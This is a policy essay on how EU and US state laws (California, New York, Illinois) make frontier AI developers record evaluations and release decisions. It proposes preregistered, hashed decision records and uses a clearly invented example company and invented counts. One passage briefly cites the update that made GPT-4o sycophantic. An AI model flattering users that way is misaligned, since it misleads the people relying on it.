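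The public gets much less, because signatories publish a summary of a Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information. The summary must describe the assessment results and safeguards at a high level, but it need not include the reasons for proceeding. Developers don't have to publish a summary for a model that meets the Code's test for being about as safe as an earlier one, or safer.

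### Developers that haven't signed the Code

Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Developers that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act, but they can show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks and to keep technical documentation, including a detailed description of their evaluation strategies and results. The European Commission treats the Code's record-keeping measure as covering this documentation duty. But the Act has no equivalent of the Code's section on reasons for proceeding. A developer that hasn't signed could document that it ran a test and report the result to the AI Office on request, but its records might not mention the release decision.

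Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by requesting information, gaining access to models and ordering recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply whether or not the developer signed. The Act doesn't require the AI Office to announce its requests for information, so the public may not hear about the first ones.

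The Act lets the Office request additional information only where it is necessary for assessing whether a developer complies. The Office could use this power to ask a developer why it released a particular model. It might not be able to ask every developer the same question just to find out which methods are most useful, although it could tally the answers it had already collected to assess compliance.

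### Similar laws in three states

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will follow on 1 January 2027. Illinois adopted SB 315 in July 2026. It is generally similar to the other two laws, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

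When such a developer releases a new model, it has to publish a transparency report. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the report includes summaries of the developer's catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. These summaries don't have to name any tests. For example, a developer might write that it had examined biological risk with benchmarks and expert red-teaming and found the risk acceptable. That would appear to satisfy the wording of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, although a regulator might demand more.

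The developer also has to publish a safety framework that covers how it reviews assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy a frontier model". The developer can write this procedure once for all its models, so it shows that results are supposed to reach the people deciding, not that any particular result did. The transparency report could come closer to showing that, because it has to summarize what else the developer did under its framework for the specific model. A developer might use this summary to report that a committee reviewed the virology results on 3 May, or it might write about computer security instead.

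These laws give some voluntary promises legal force. If a large developer breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, New York's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If the framework covered by the law includes a commitment like OpenAI's to document why it accepts a model's remaining risks, failing to do so could lead to a fine.

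Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years. This duty covers only what they redacted, so the law doesn't require them to keep the results of a test that their report never mentioned.

Large developers also send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. In California, these summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, and the state's *SB 53* exempts them from public records requests. The summaries may be the only documents a state receives about a powerful model that its developer uses but never releases.

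### The duty that New York repealed

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2025. It would have required large developers to record the specific tests and results behind their assessments, in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, and to keep these records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. The legislature then repealed the whole article and replaced it with the text described above, much of which matches California's. The new rules on transparency, reporting and disclosure do not require developers to keep records of specific tests. The state's Department of Financial Services, which will house an office to carry out the act, can make rules and might restore part of that requirement.

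The state also lost a right to see documents. The 2025 version required developers to give the attorney general and the state's homeland security division access to unredacted copies of their safety protocols, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The law firm also lists an annual independent audit among the requirements, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that an earlier amendment had already removed it. The version that takes effect in January doesn't require an audit.

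A regulator could have used the records required before the repeal to count how many large developers ran a given test and to check whether they ran it in the same format. The regulator would still have needed other evidence to learn whether anyone acted on the results.

### Outside auditors

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The auditor's report must cover whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the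 senior staff responsible have enough authority.

Because the law requires a developer to follow its own framework, an auditor could pick five releases and ask for the documents that executives received before each one. These would be good evidence of whether the executives had considered the test results, but the law doesn't require the auditor to look for them. The audit report must describe the audit's method and the nature of the information reviewed, but it doesn't have to name any evaluation.

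The auditor may also leave with few written records, since the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. The developer then publishes a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. DLA Piper (2026) finds no provision giving any state body an explicit right to the unredacted report. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five more years.

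Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process and give officers and directors quarterly summaries, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Employees could use it to report problems an auditor might miss, such as executives ignoring a worrying evaluation result, though the public would probably never find out.

California's governor signed two related bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, in September 2026. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, which may help developers find one, but SB 53 doesn't require an audit. SB 813 began as a plan for the state to designate private bodies that would certify AI models. If certifiers eventually review models, they will record why they issued a certificate, which may differ from why the developer released the model.

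In the same month, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is not legally enforceable, so no public body can use it to demand documents. The federal testing framework might require participating developers to keep some records, but the White House hasn't disclosed its terms.

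### The duties side by side

The last column gives the highest level of use that a developer's minimum compliance could normally establish. Developers can always volunteer more.

| Regime | What the developer writes down | Who receives it | What the public sees | How long the developer keeps it | Highest level of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, for signatories | Model Report with results and reasons for proceeding; key decisions | AI Office, almost unredacted | A summary, in some cases | Ten years for evaluations; unclear for key decisions | Cited as a reason |
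| EU AI Act alone | Technical documentation with evaluation methods and results | AI Office, on request | No evaluation results | Ten years, if the developer is outside the EU and has a representative there | Reported, to the Office |
| California SB 53 | Framework; transparency report; internal-use summaries | The public; Office of Emergency Services for internal use | Framework and report, with redactions | Five years for redacted material | Reported, in summary |
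| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | The public; Department of Financial Services for internal use | Framework and report, with redactions | Five years for redacted material | Reported, in summary |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same, plus an auditor's annual report | The public; emergency management agency; attorney general | Also an audit summary and redacted audit report | Five years for redacted material; longer for the audit report | Considered, if the auditor checks |
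| White House accord | No enforceable duty | No public body by right | Whatever a company chooses to publish | No enforceable period | None |

### Could a regulator count the decisions?

Suppose an official at the AI Office wants to know how many release decisions in 2027 depended on a particular virology benchmark. The official has better documents than anyone in the three states, but would still have difficulty at each step.

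The official first needs a list of decisions. Developers write Model Reports for models they put on the market, so a model they decide to withhold may not have one. A count based on Model Reports could miss a decision like OpenAI's to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The state transparency reports have the same gap, because developers don't have to publish them until they make a model available to others. The official could ask for records of key decisions, but would have to know that the shelved model existed.

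The state laws also don't cover every model update. Each developer decides whether a model has changed enough to need a new report, and explains in its framework how it makes that decision. The laws cover only catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The update that made GPT-4o sycophantic probably would not have counted as a large enough change or a catastrophic risk.

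Next, the official has to find the benchmark in the reports. This is feasible in the EU, where signatories must describe the tests they ran, although the same name can refer to different formats. A state official working from public summaries might find no test names. Illinois requires these summaries in a machine-readable format, which would help if the law also required separate fields for the test's name and version. Without that requirement, a developer could put ordinary paragraphs into a structured file.

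The hardest step is working out how the benchmark affected the decision, because developers explain their reasons in free text that officials have to interpret. When decisive uses are rare, even a careful reader will overcount them. Suppose developers released 40 models and the benchmark was decisive for four of them. An official reading the reports recognizes nine in ten of the decisive cases, but also misreads one in ten of the others as decisive. The expected count is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 36 = 7.2, which is nearly twice the true number, and half of the counted cases are mistakes.

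If the reports lack the necessary information, better reading won't fix this. A developer can describe the benchmark, give the score, explain why the risk is acceptable and cite the score as a reason without saying what it would have done if the score had been worse. The AI Office could probably count the releases for which developers ran the benchmark and roughly count those where they cited it. It could tell that the benchmark was decisive only where a risk tier was tied to a score in advance or a developer volunteered the information.

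Counts from European and American reports are hard to combine because the different legal definitions lead them to cover different models and tests. The EU presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the states' threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore need documentation in the EU but fall outside the three state laws. The Code also requires every signatory to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, which the states' definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention.

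Secrecy affects each regulator differently. The AI Office receives nearly everything but has to protect commercial secrets, so outsiders couldn't check its count. State officials mostly see what the public sees, apart from the internal-use summaries, but they could still publish totals. New York's office must report anonymized, aggregated information about safety incidents every year from 2028 and may add anything else it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. But there are so few large developers that if a total were one, readers might guess which company it referred to.

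A shortage of staff would probably hinder checking the reports more than reading them. If all 28 reports that Free Systems collected were as long as the one for GPT-6 Astra, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 52 hours to read them. Checking a report against the developer's emails, minutes and test logs could take weeks for a single release, and requires people who understand both the tests and the company. California and Illinois have given this work to emergency management agencies. New York plans a dedicated office and will charge large developers for its costs, so the office's budget may be easier to expand.

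### The developers' case, and the replies

California deliberately passed a modest law, SB 53, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as taking a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Developers can argue that detailed rules about tests would soon be out of date because benchmarks saturate quickly. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, counters that "mere transparency is insufficient" and notes that several companies have already discovered people using their models for cyberattacks. The group wants stronger regulation than a record-keeping duty, but the developers' argument is also weak against that duty alone, because a law can require developers to record why they released a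 model without prescribing any test.

The complaint about cost is partly justified. A developer may have to serve several regulators with different deadlines, and lawyers will want to review anything that explains a decision. Industry commenters on a draft of the Code asked to update Model Reports only when a model's risk changed significantly. The final Code requires an update at least every six months for a developer's most capable models, but waives it in some cases, including when the model hasn't changed. One Model Report can also cover several related models, small companies can give less detail, and New York and Illinois accept a system card that contains the required information.

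Explaining a decision should also take far less work than running the tests, since the people involved have presumably discussed their reasons already and mostly need to write them down. The more serious problem may be that developers produce long documents for regulators that their own executives never read. Barrett and colleagues' warning about coherent safety cases that nobody understands applies here too, particularly if AI systems write the first draft.

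Developers can point out that a full Model Report contains details that public reports leave out because they could help an attacker. If the AI Office holds these reports from every major developer, a single breach could expose them all. The Code lets the Office specify a secure channel for access, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Illinois lets developers keep the material on their own premises, which protects it better, but an official comparing 40 releases would then have to rely on whatever the auditors could take off site.

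Liability is the hardest objection to answer. A court can check a specific statement like "the virology score persuaded us" against the developer's emails, while "we considered all the evidence" would be hard to prove false. Laws that punish misleading statements without requiring specific ones therefore give developers a reason to be vague. New York and Illinois weaken that reason by exempting statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Their exemptions from public records requests also keep some documents from journalists and competitors, but wouldn't necessarily keep them out of a lawsuit.

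Developers may worry most about recording that someone objected. A memo showing that three safety staff opposed a launch could hurt the developer if the model later caused harm, even if the decision was reasonable. The memo could also help the developer by proving that executives weighed the objection and added a safeguard in response. The Code states that a developer that reports a serious incident isn't admitting wrongdoing, but it gives no such assurance to one that reports a worrying test result and explains why it released the model anyway.

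## What would a usable record contain?

A record that shows which tests inform release decisions needs four parts: a stable name and version for each test, an entry written before anyone runs the test, a record of the decision, and rules on who may see what. Free software already handles much of the naming and versioning and some of the advance entries. Developers keep parts of the decision record for regulators, but nobody yet publishes an index of the tests or checks one against those private files.

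### Naming the test

Two scores on the same benchmark can come from different tests, as with the Virology Capabilities Test. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) notes that LLaMA 65B scored both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, when evaluators used different harnesses, the software that puts questions to a model and grades its answers. The test can also change when the harness stays the same. When Batzner and colleagues reran one benchmark with its official recipe, the rerun drew different examples because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows. The record therefore needs version numbers for the software as well as the questions.

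Every Eval Ever is a shared format for such details, with a public database. Each entry covers one run and has up to five blocks of information:

- who produced the result, and whether they also developed the model
- which model they tested and how they reached it
- the settings
- the scores and how to read them
- the model's answers to individual questions, if the evaluator shares them.

Every run gets its own identifier, and nobody can edit an entry once the database has accepted it. A correction is a new entry, and the old one stays with a pointer to its replacement. A faulty entry also stays, marked as retracted, with a reason. Batzner and colleagues had not yet had a dispute that tested these rules. By May 2026, the database held results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks.

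The format has two gaps for tracking release decisions. It assigns an identifier to each run, so ten developers that run the same benchmark get ten identifiers, and analysts have to match them up. It also has no field for the decision a test informs. Such a field would have had trouble qualifying, because the project normally included a field only if an existing tool or publication already reported it, and developers rarely report how a test bears on a decision.

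*Evaluation Cards*, a project built partly on this database, helps with the first gap. It maps the different names for a benchmark to one identifier and gives each score a path with five levels. For GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH", for example, the levels are the MATH family, a composite index from the firm Artificial Analysis, the benchmark MATH-500, its advanced questions and the accuracy metric. With a version number added, this kind of path could serve as a method's name in an adoption record.

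The project also surveyed what evaluators disclose, across 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results. It found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, developers had filled in none of the basic settings and outsiders about 17%. The survey covers published results of all kinds, including scores copied from leaderboards, so it doesn't measure how well developers document their safety tests in private.

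The second gap remains. The *Evaluation Cards* checklist includes the link between a test and a decision, but the live site has no field for it. The site collects only what evaluators are likely to have published, and leaves plans made before a test to separate preregistration systems. It has a field for a link to such a plan, but that field was empty for all 635 benchmarks.

### Entering the test before running it

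Preregistration means writing down a plan before carrying it out, as many researchers in medicine, psychology and economics now do. According to *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023), this lets readers see which choices came before the results and compare the plan with the final paper to find results that were left out.

In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues adapt preregistration to AI evaluations. Evaluators register their goals, design and plan, and later explain any departure from them. Carro and colleagues point out that readers of recent system cards from the largest developers can't tell whether the cards leave out other tests run on the model.

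An entry for a release decision can be much shorter than a research protocol. It has to list the test, the model, the decision and the result that would change that decision. The last item corresponds to the refutation criterion that McCaslin and colleagues apply to safety reports.

A developer may not want to publish an entry about a model it hasn't announced, but it can publish a hash of the entry instead. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code (64 characters for SHA-256, a common choice). Changing one character in the file changes the code completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. Suppose the entry sets a threshold of 50% and the developer publishes its hash in March. If in May the developer shows a regulator a file that says 60%, that file's hash won't match the published one. An independent timestamp on the published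 hash proves that the original file existed by March.

The entry also needs a long random string. Without one, an outsider who guessed the rest of the wording could hash all 101 versions from 0% to 100% and see which code matched.

A small open-source tool called PRML does most of this. It puts nine fields, including the metric and the threshold, into a file, then hashes the file and obtains a timestamp. Anyone can later check the receipt offline. In a funding appeal, Manifund's *PRML*, its developer claims only that the tool proves the threshold was set before the result. It can't yet link the hashed file to evidence from the run.

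A timestamp also doesn't show whether the developer had already run the test. A developer could get a score of 48% in February, then commit to a 50% threshold in March. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) has researchers attest that they haven't started collecting data, and accepts that this makes cheating a greater risk to their reputation but doesn't rule it out. Committing before the model exists is safer. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) did this, registering its protocol on 25 March 2026 and then testing six models released afterwards. A developer could file its entry before it saves the final checkpoint, although scores from earlier checkpoints would still give it a good idea of what to expect.

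A developer could also file several entries for one test, with thresholds of 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%. If the model scored 55%, the developer could open only the 60% entry, and every hash would still be genuine. Numbering the entries for each model and requiring the developer to open all of them to a regulator would prevent this.

The hardest case is a test with no entry, since a list of hashes omits whatever nobody hashed. Whoever holds the questions can sometimes force an entry. In *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of AI models of fluids, software opened the sealed test data only if the researchers had committed their plan and left it unmodified. An external evaluator with a private question set could similarly withhold its questions until the test had an entry. This would not help with tests that a developer builds and runs itself.

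### Recording the decision

The decision record comes next, and someone has to write it on the day of the decision. It lists the options, the evidence by entry number, the reasons, any dissent and who signed. It should also list anything that had already narrowed the options, such as a launch date promised to a customer or a plan made in advance, like Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.

Models that a developer shelves need records too, so a record shouldn't depend on a release. A developer could open one whenever a model finishes training and add to it each time the model moves to a new group of users. If executives weigh several tests together, they can write one rule for the set, for instance that any two of three flags will stop the release. Otherwise, each test can look dispensable when examined alone.

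### One entry in full

The company, the model and the test below are invented.

| Written | Field | Entry | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March 2027 | Number | Northfield, Heron 3, entry 7 of 12 | Public at once |
| 2 March | Commitment | SHA-256 hash of the fields dated 2 March, with an independent timestamp | Public at once |
| 2 March | Test | Halden Virology Test 2.1; 300 questions; the model selects every correct answer | Public at release |
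| 2 March | Set-up | Test runner 5.2; one attempt per question; biology filter off | Regulator |
| 2 March | Model version | Final checkpoint, due 9 March | Public at release |
| 2 March | Decision served | Whether Heron 3 can go on general release with the standard biology filter | Public at release |
| 2 March | Current plan | General release on 25 March with the standard filter | Regulator |
| 2 March | Result that would change it | 45% or more: no general release until a stronger filter passes a safeguard test | Public at release |
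| 2 March | Forecast | 38%, with a one-in-five chance of reaching 45% | Regulator |
| 12 March | Result | 52% (95% interval 46% to 58%) on the checkpoint saved 9 March | Public at release |
| 12 March | Deviations | Two questions dropped before scoring because of errors in the answer key | Public at release |
| 17 March | Options | Release as planned; wait for the stronger filter; partners only | Regulator |
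| 17 March | Decision | Wait for the stronger filter | Public at release |
| 17 March | Reasons | Entry 7 crossed its threshold; in entry 9, red-teamers got useful help with two steps | Summary public at release |
| 17 March | Dissent | One of five reviewers wanted to wait for an uplift trial as well; the others thought the filter enough | Regulator |
| 17 March | Signed | Chief executive; head of safety | Regulator |
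| 8 April | Outcome | The stronger filter passed on 6 April; general release on 8 April | Public at release |

Northfield set the threshold before the checkpoint, and after the result it changed its plan as described in the entry. That is better evidence of a decisive test than developers have published for any of the releases discussed earlier, but it isn't proof. The red-teamers' finding also supported waiting for the stronger filter, so Northfield might have waited even if the virology score had been 40%.

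### Who sees what

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian government, suggests three levels of detail: one for the public, one for trusted bodies such as governments, and one for the developer. The invented entry uses the first two. At first, the public index shows only that Northfield has filed a seventh entry for a model. At release, it adds the test, the threshold, the result and the decision. The regulator can see the full entry throughout, or the developer can keep the confidential fields on its own premises and show them to the regulator on request.

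Someone outside the company then has to check that the index and the files agree. Checking that each line in the index has a file with the right hash is easy. The more important check is whether every test in the developer's logs has a line in the index. An auditor can check a random sample of the logs. Suppose a developer ran 50 tests on a model and left five out of the index. An auditor who picks ten of the 50 at random has a 69% chance of finding at least one of the five, and one who picks 20 has a 93% chance. These odds assume that the logs are complete. The auditor would miss a test run on a machine outside the usual system unless an employee reported it.

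### Counting adoption

Suppose a regulator collects the entries for one virology test over several years. In that time, developers made 40 release decisions within the test's context of use. All figures are invented.

| What happened | Decisions | Share of the 40 |
|---|---|---|
| A developer ran the test | 30 | 75% |
| It reported the result publicly | 24 | 60% |
| It cited the result as a reason | 12 | 30% |
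| It had stated in advance a result that would change the decision | 5 | 12.5% |

The table has no row for "considered", because somebody would have to read the minutes of each meeting to fill it in.

Six of the 30 runs, or 20%, went unreported. Without an index, an outsider would see 24 decisions with a report and 16 without, and couldn't tell the six where the result was withheld from the ten where nobody ran the test. With an index, anyone can ask for the six missing results by name.

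All four percentages depend on who determines which release decisions are eligible. If developers could declare the test irrelevant to the ten releases where they didn't run it, the share that ran it would rise from 75% to 100% with no change in testing. The body that defines the context of use should decide which decisions are eligible, and the record should list the exclusions. The record should also start before any official approval of the test, as the KCCQ counts showed.

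The 12.5% measures how often developers made a commitment, not how often a test was decisive. The share of decisive tests could be lower. In any of the five cases, the developer might have ignored its own rule if the result had been bad, or another test might have led to the same choice, as with Heron 3. The threshold could also have been so high that no plausible model would reach it. But the share could also be higher, since a result may have changed some of the other 35 decisions without any rule written beforehand.

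Following the commitments over time would help. Suppose the result crossed the threshold in two of the five cases, and both times the developer did what it had promised. That is encouraging, but developers that kept such promises only half the time would still keep two out of two a quarter of the time. They would keep ten out of ten only about one time in a thousand.

### Objections to the design

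Executives could make a release decision for commercial reasons and write the safety reasons afterwards. Dated records keep them from inventing a threshold after seeing the score, and publishing a hash of the decision record the same day keeps them from secretly rewriting it if the model later causes problems. But the dates don't show whether the stated reasons were the real ones. A regulator could compare the record with emails from that week, which is slow, or look for a developer whose stated reasons never went against its commercial interests.

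Developers are more likely to treat the record as a box-ticking exercise than to lie in it. Carro and colleagues worry that forms completed after an evaluation can "wash" questionable practices, and *Evaluation Cards* describes a similar risk, that developers will present complete paperwork as proof of good testing. The project gives no grades or pass marks, partly for this reason. ISED adds that rigid reporting rules can encourage gaming. Short entries help because a developer can't fill the field for "result that would change the decision" with a paragraph about its commitment to safety. It can still write "none", and should be allowed to, since an honest "none" shows that the test served some other purpose.

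A developer could also choose tests that it knows the model will pass, or set thresholds out of reach. This is why the invented entry includes a forecast of how likely each threshold is to be crossed. If a developer puts that chance at 1%, it expects the test to change its plans about once in a hundred runs. A threshold that is rarely crossed isn't necessarily lax, but a reviewer would know to check it. The forecast could be dishonest too, though a developer that files dozens of them will find it hard to hide a consistent bias. The index also shows which tests a developer has dropped and which ones its competitors run. It still takes a reviewer with expertise in the subject to establish that a test measures the danger it is meant to measure.

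Legal exposure is a harder problem, and hashing makes it slightly worse. A published hash shows everyone, including people suing the developer, that a particular document exists, so the developer can't discard it unnoticed. Since confidentiality may not keep the dissent field out of a lawsuit, a legislature could bar the use of recorded dissent as evidence of fault while leaving test results available to the courts. Records would then be more likely to be frank, but people harmed by a model would lose some evidence that might have helped them. Whether the benefit would justify that loss depends on how much franker the records would become, which nobody has measured.

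Finally, there may be too few developers for anonymous statistics. If the five commitments in the example came from two companies, either could subtract its own number from the total and learn the other's. A regulator can pool several years of data or withhold any total that covers fewer than, say, four companies, but with so few large developers it would withhold a lot. It may be better to keep anonymity for the reasons and the dissent, and not promise it for facts that the public index reveals at release. Some useful totals, such as how often staff objected to a launch, might then take years to appear.

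### Which parts exist already

| Part | What it can remedy | What it can't | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and version | Confusion between different tests with one name | Poor tests | Every Eval Ever; Evaluation Cards |
| Entry before testing | Thresholds moved after the result | Tests that nobody entered; thresholds set too high | PREP-Eval; PRML |
| Decision record | Reasons revised later; forgotten dissent | False reasons written on the day | Records of key decisions under the EU Code, with no fixed form |
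| Public index | Unreported results that nobody knows to ask for | Results withheld despite requests | Nothing for release decisions |
| Outside check | Gaps between the index and the files | Tests run outside the logged systems | Illinois audits from 2028, which need not cover this |

The naming tools suit benchmarks best. Batzner and colleagues write that their format works best for text-based tests of a single model and only partly supports tests involving several agents or human preferences. Uplift trials and expert red-teaming would need their own fields, such as the number of participants and their training. The database also depends on voluntary contributions. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* notes that developers can still withhold settings, although the omission is then visible.

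Official guidance has moved towards writing entries in advance. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government AI institutes, starts with defining an evaluation's objectives and choosing tests that meet them, as does NIST's draft on automated benchmarks. ISED asks evaluators to state a test's purpose and the context of use it is meant to inform. Recording the release decision and the threshold as well would take two more lines.

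Practice is well behind the guidance. Singapore's government runs a scheme in which companies have their AI products tested, and asks them to publish their pass thresholds. PRML's developer read all 29 published case studies and could work out the decision rule in three. He has an interest in finding a gap, but he has published his notes on each document, so others can check the count. His tool has almost no users. One assurance firm told him that its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing, which he calls the best objection he has heard. It is a fair point for the firm's clients, who can read the plan, but an adoption record would serve people outside the contract, who can't. According to Manifund, he will stop developing the tool unless, by 1 February 2027, somebody makes its receipts a condition for accepting an evaluation, pays for work that uses it, or builds it into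 a testing framework.
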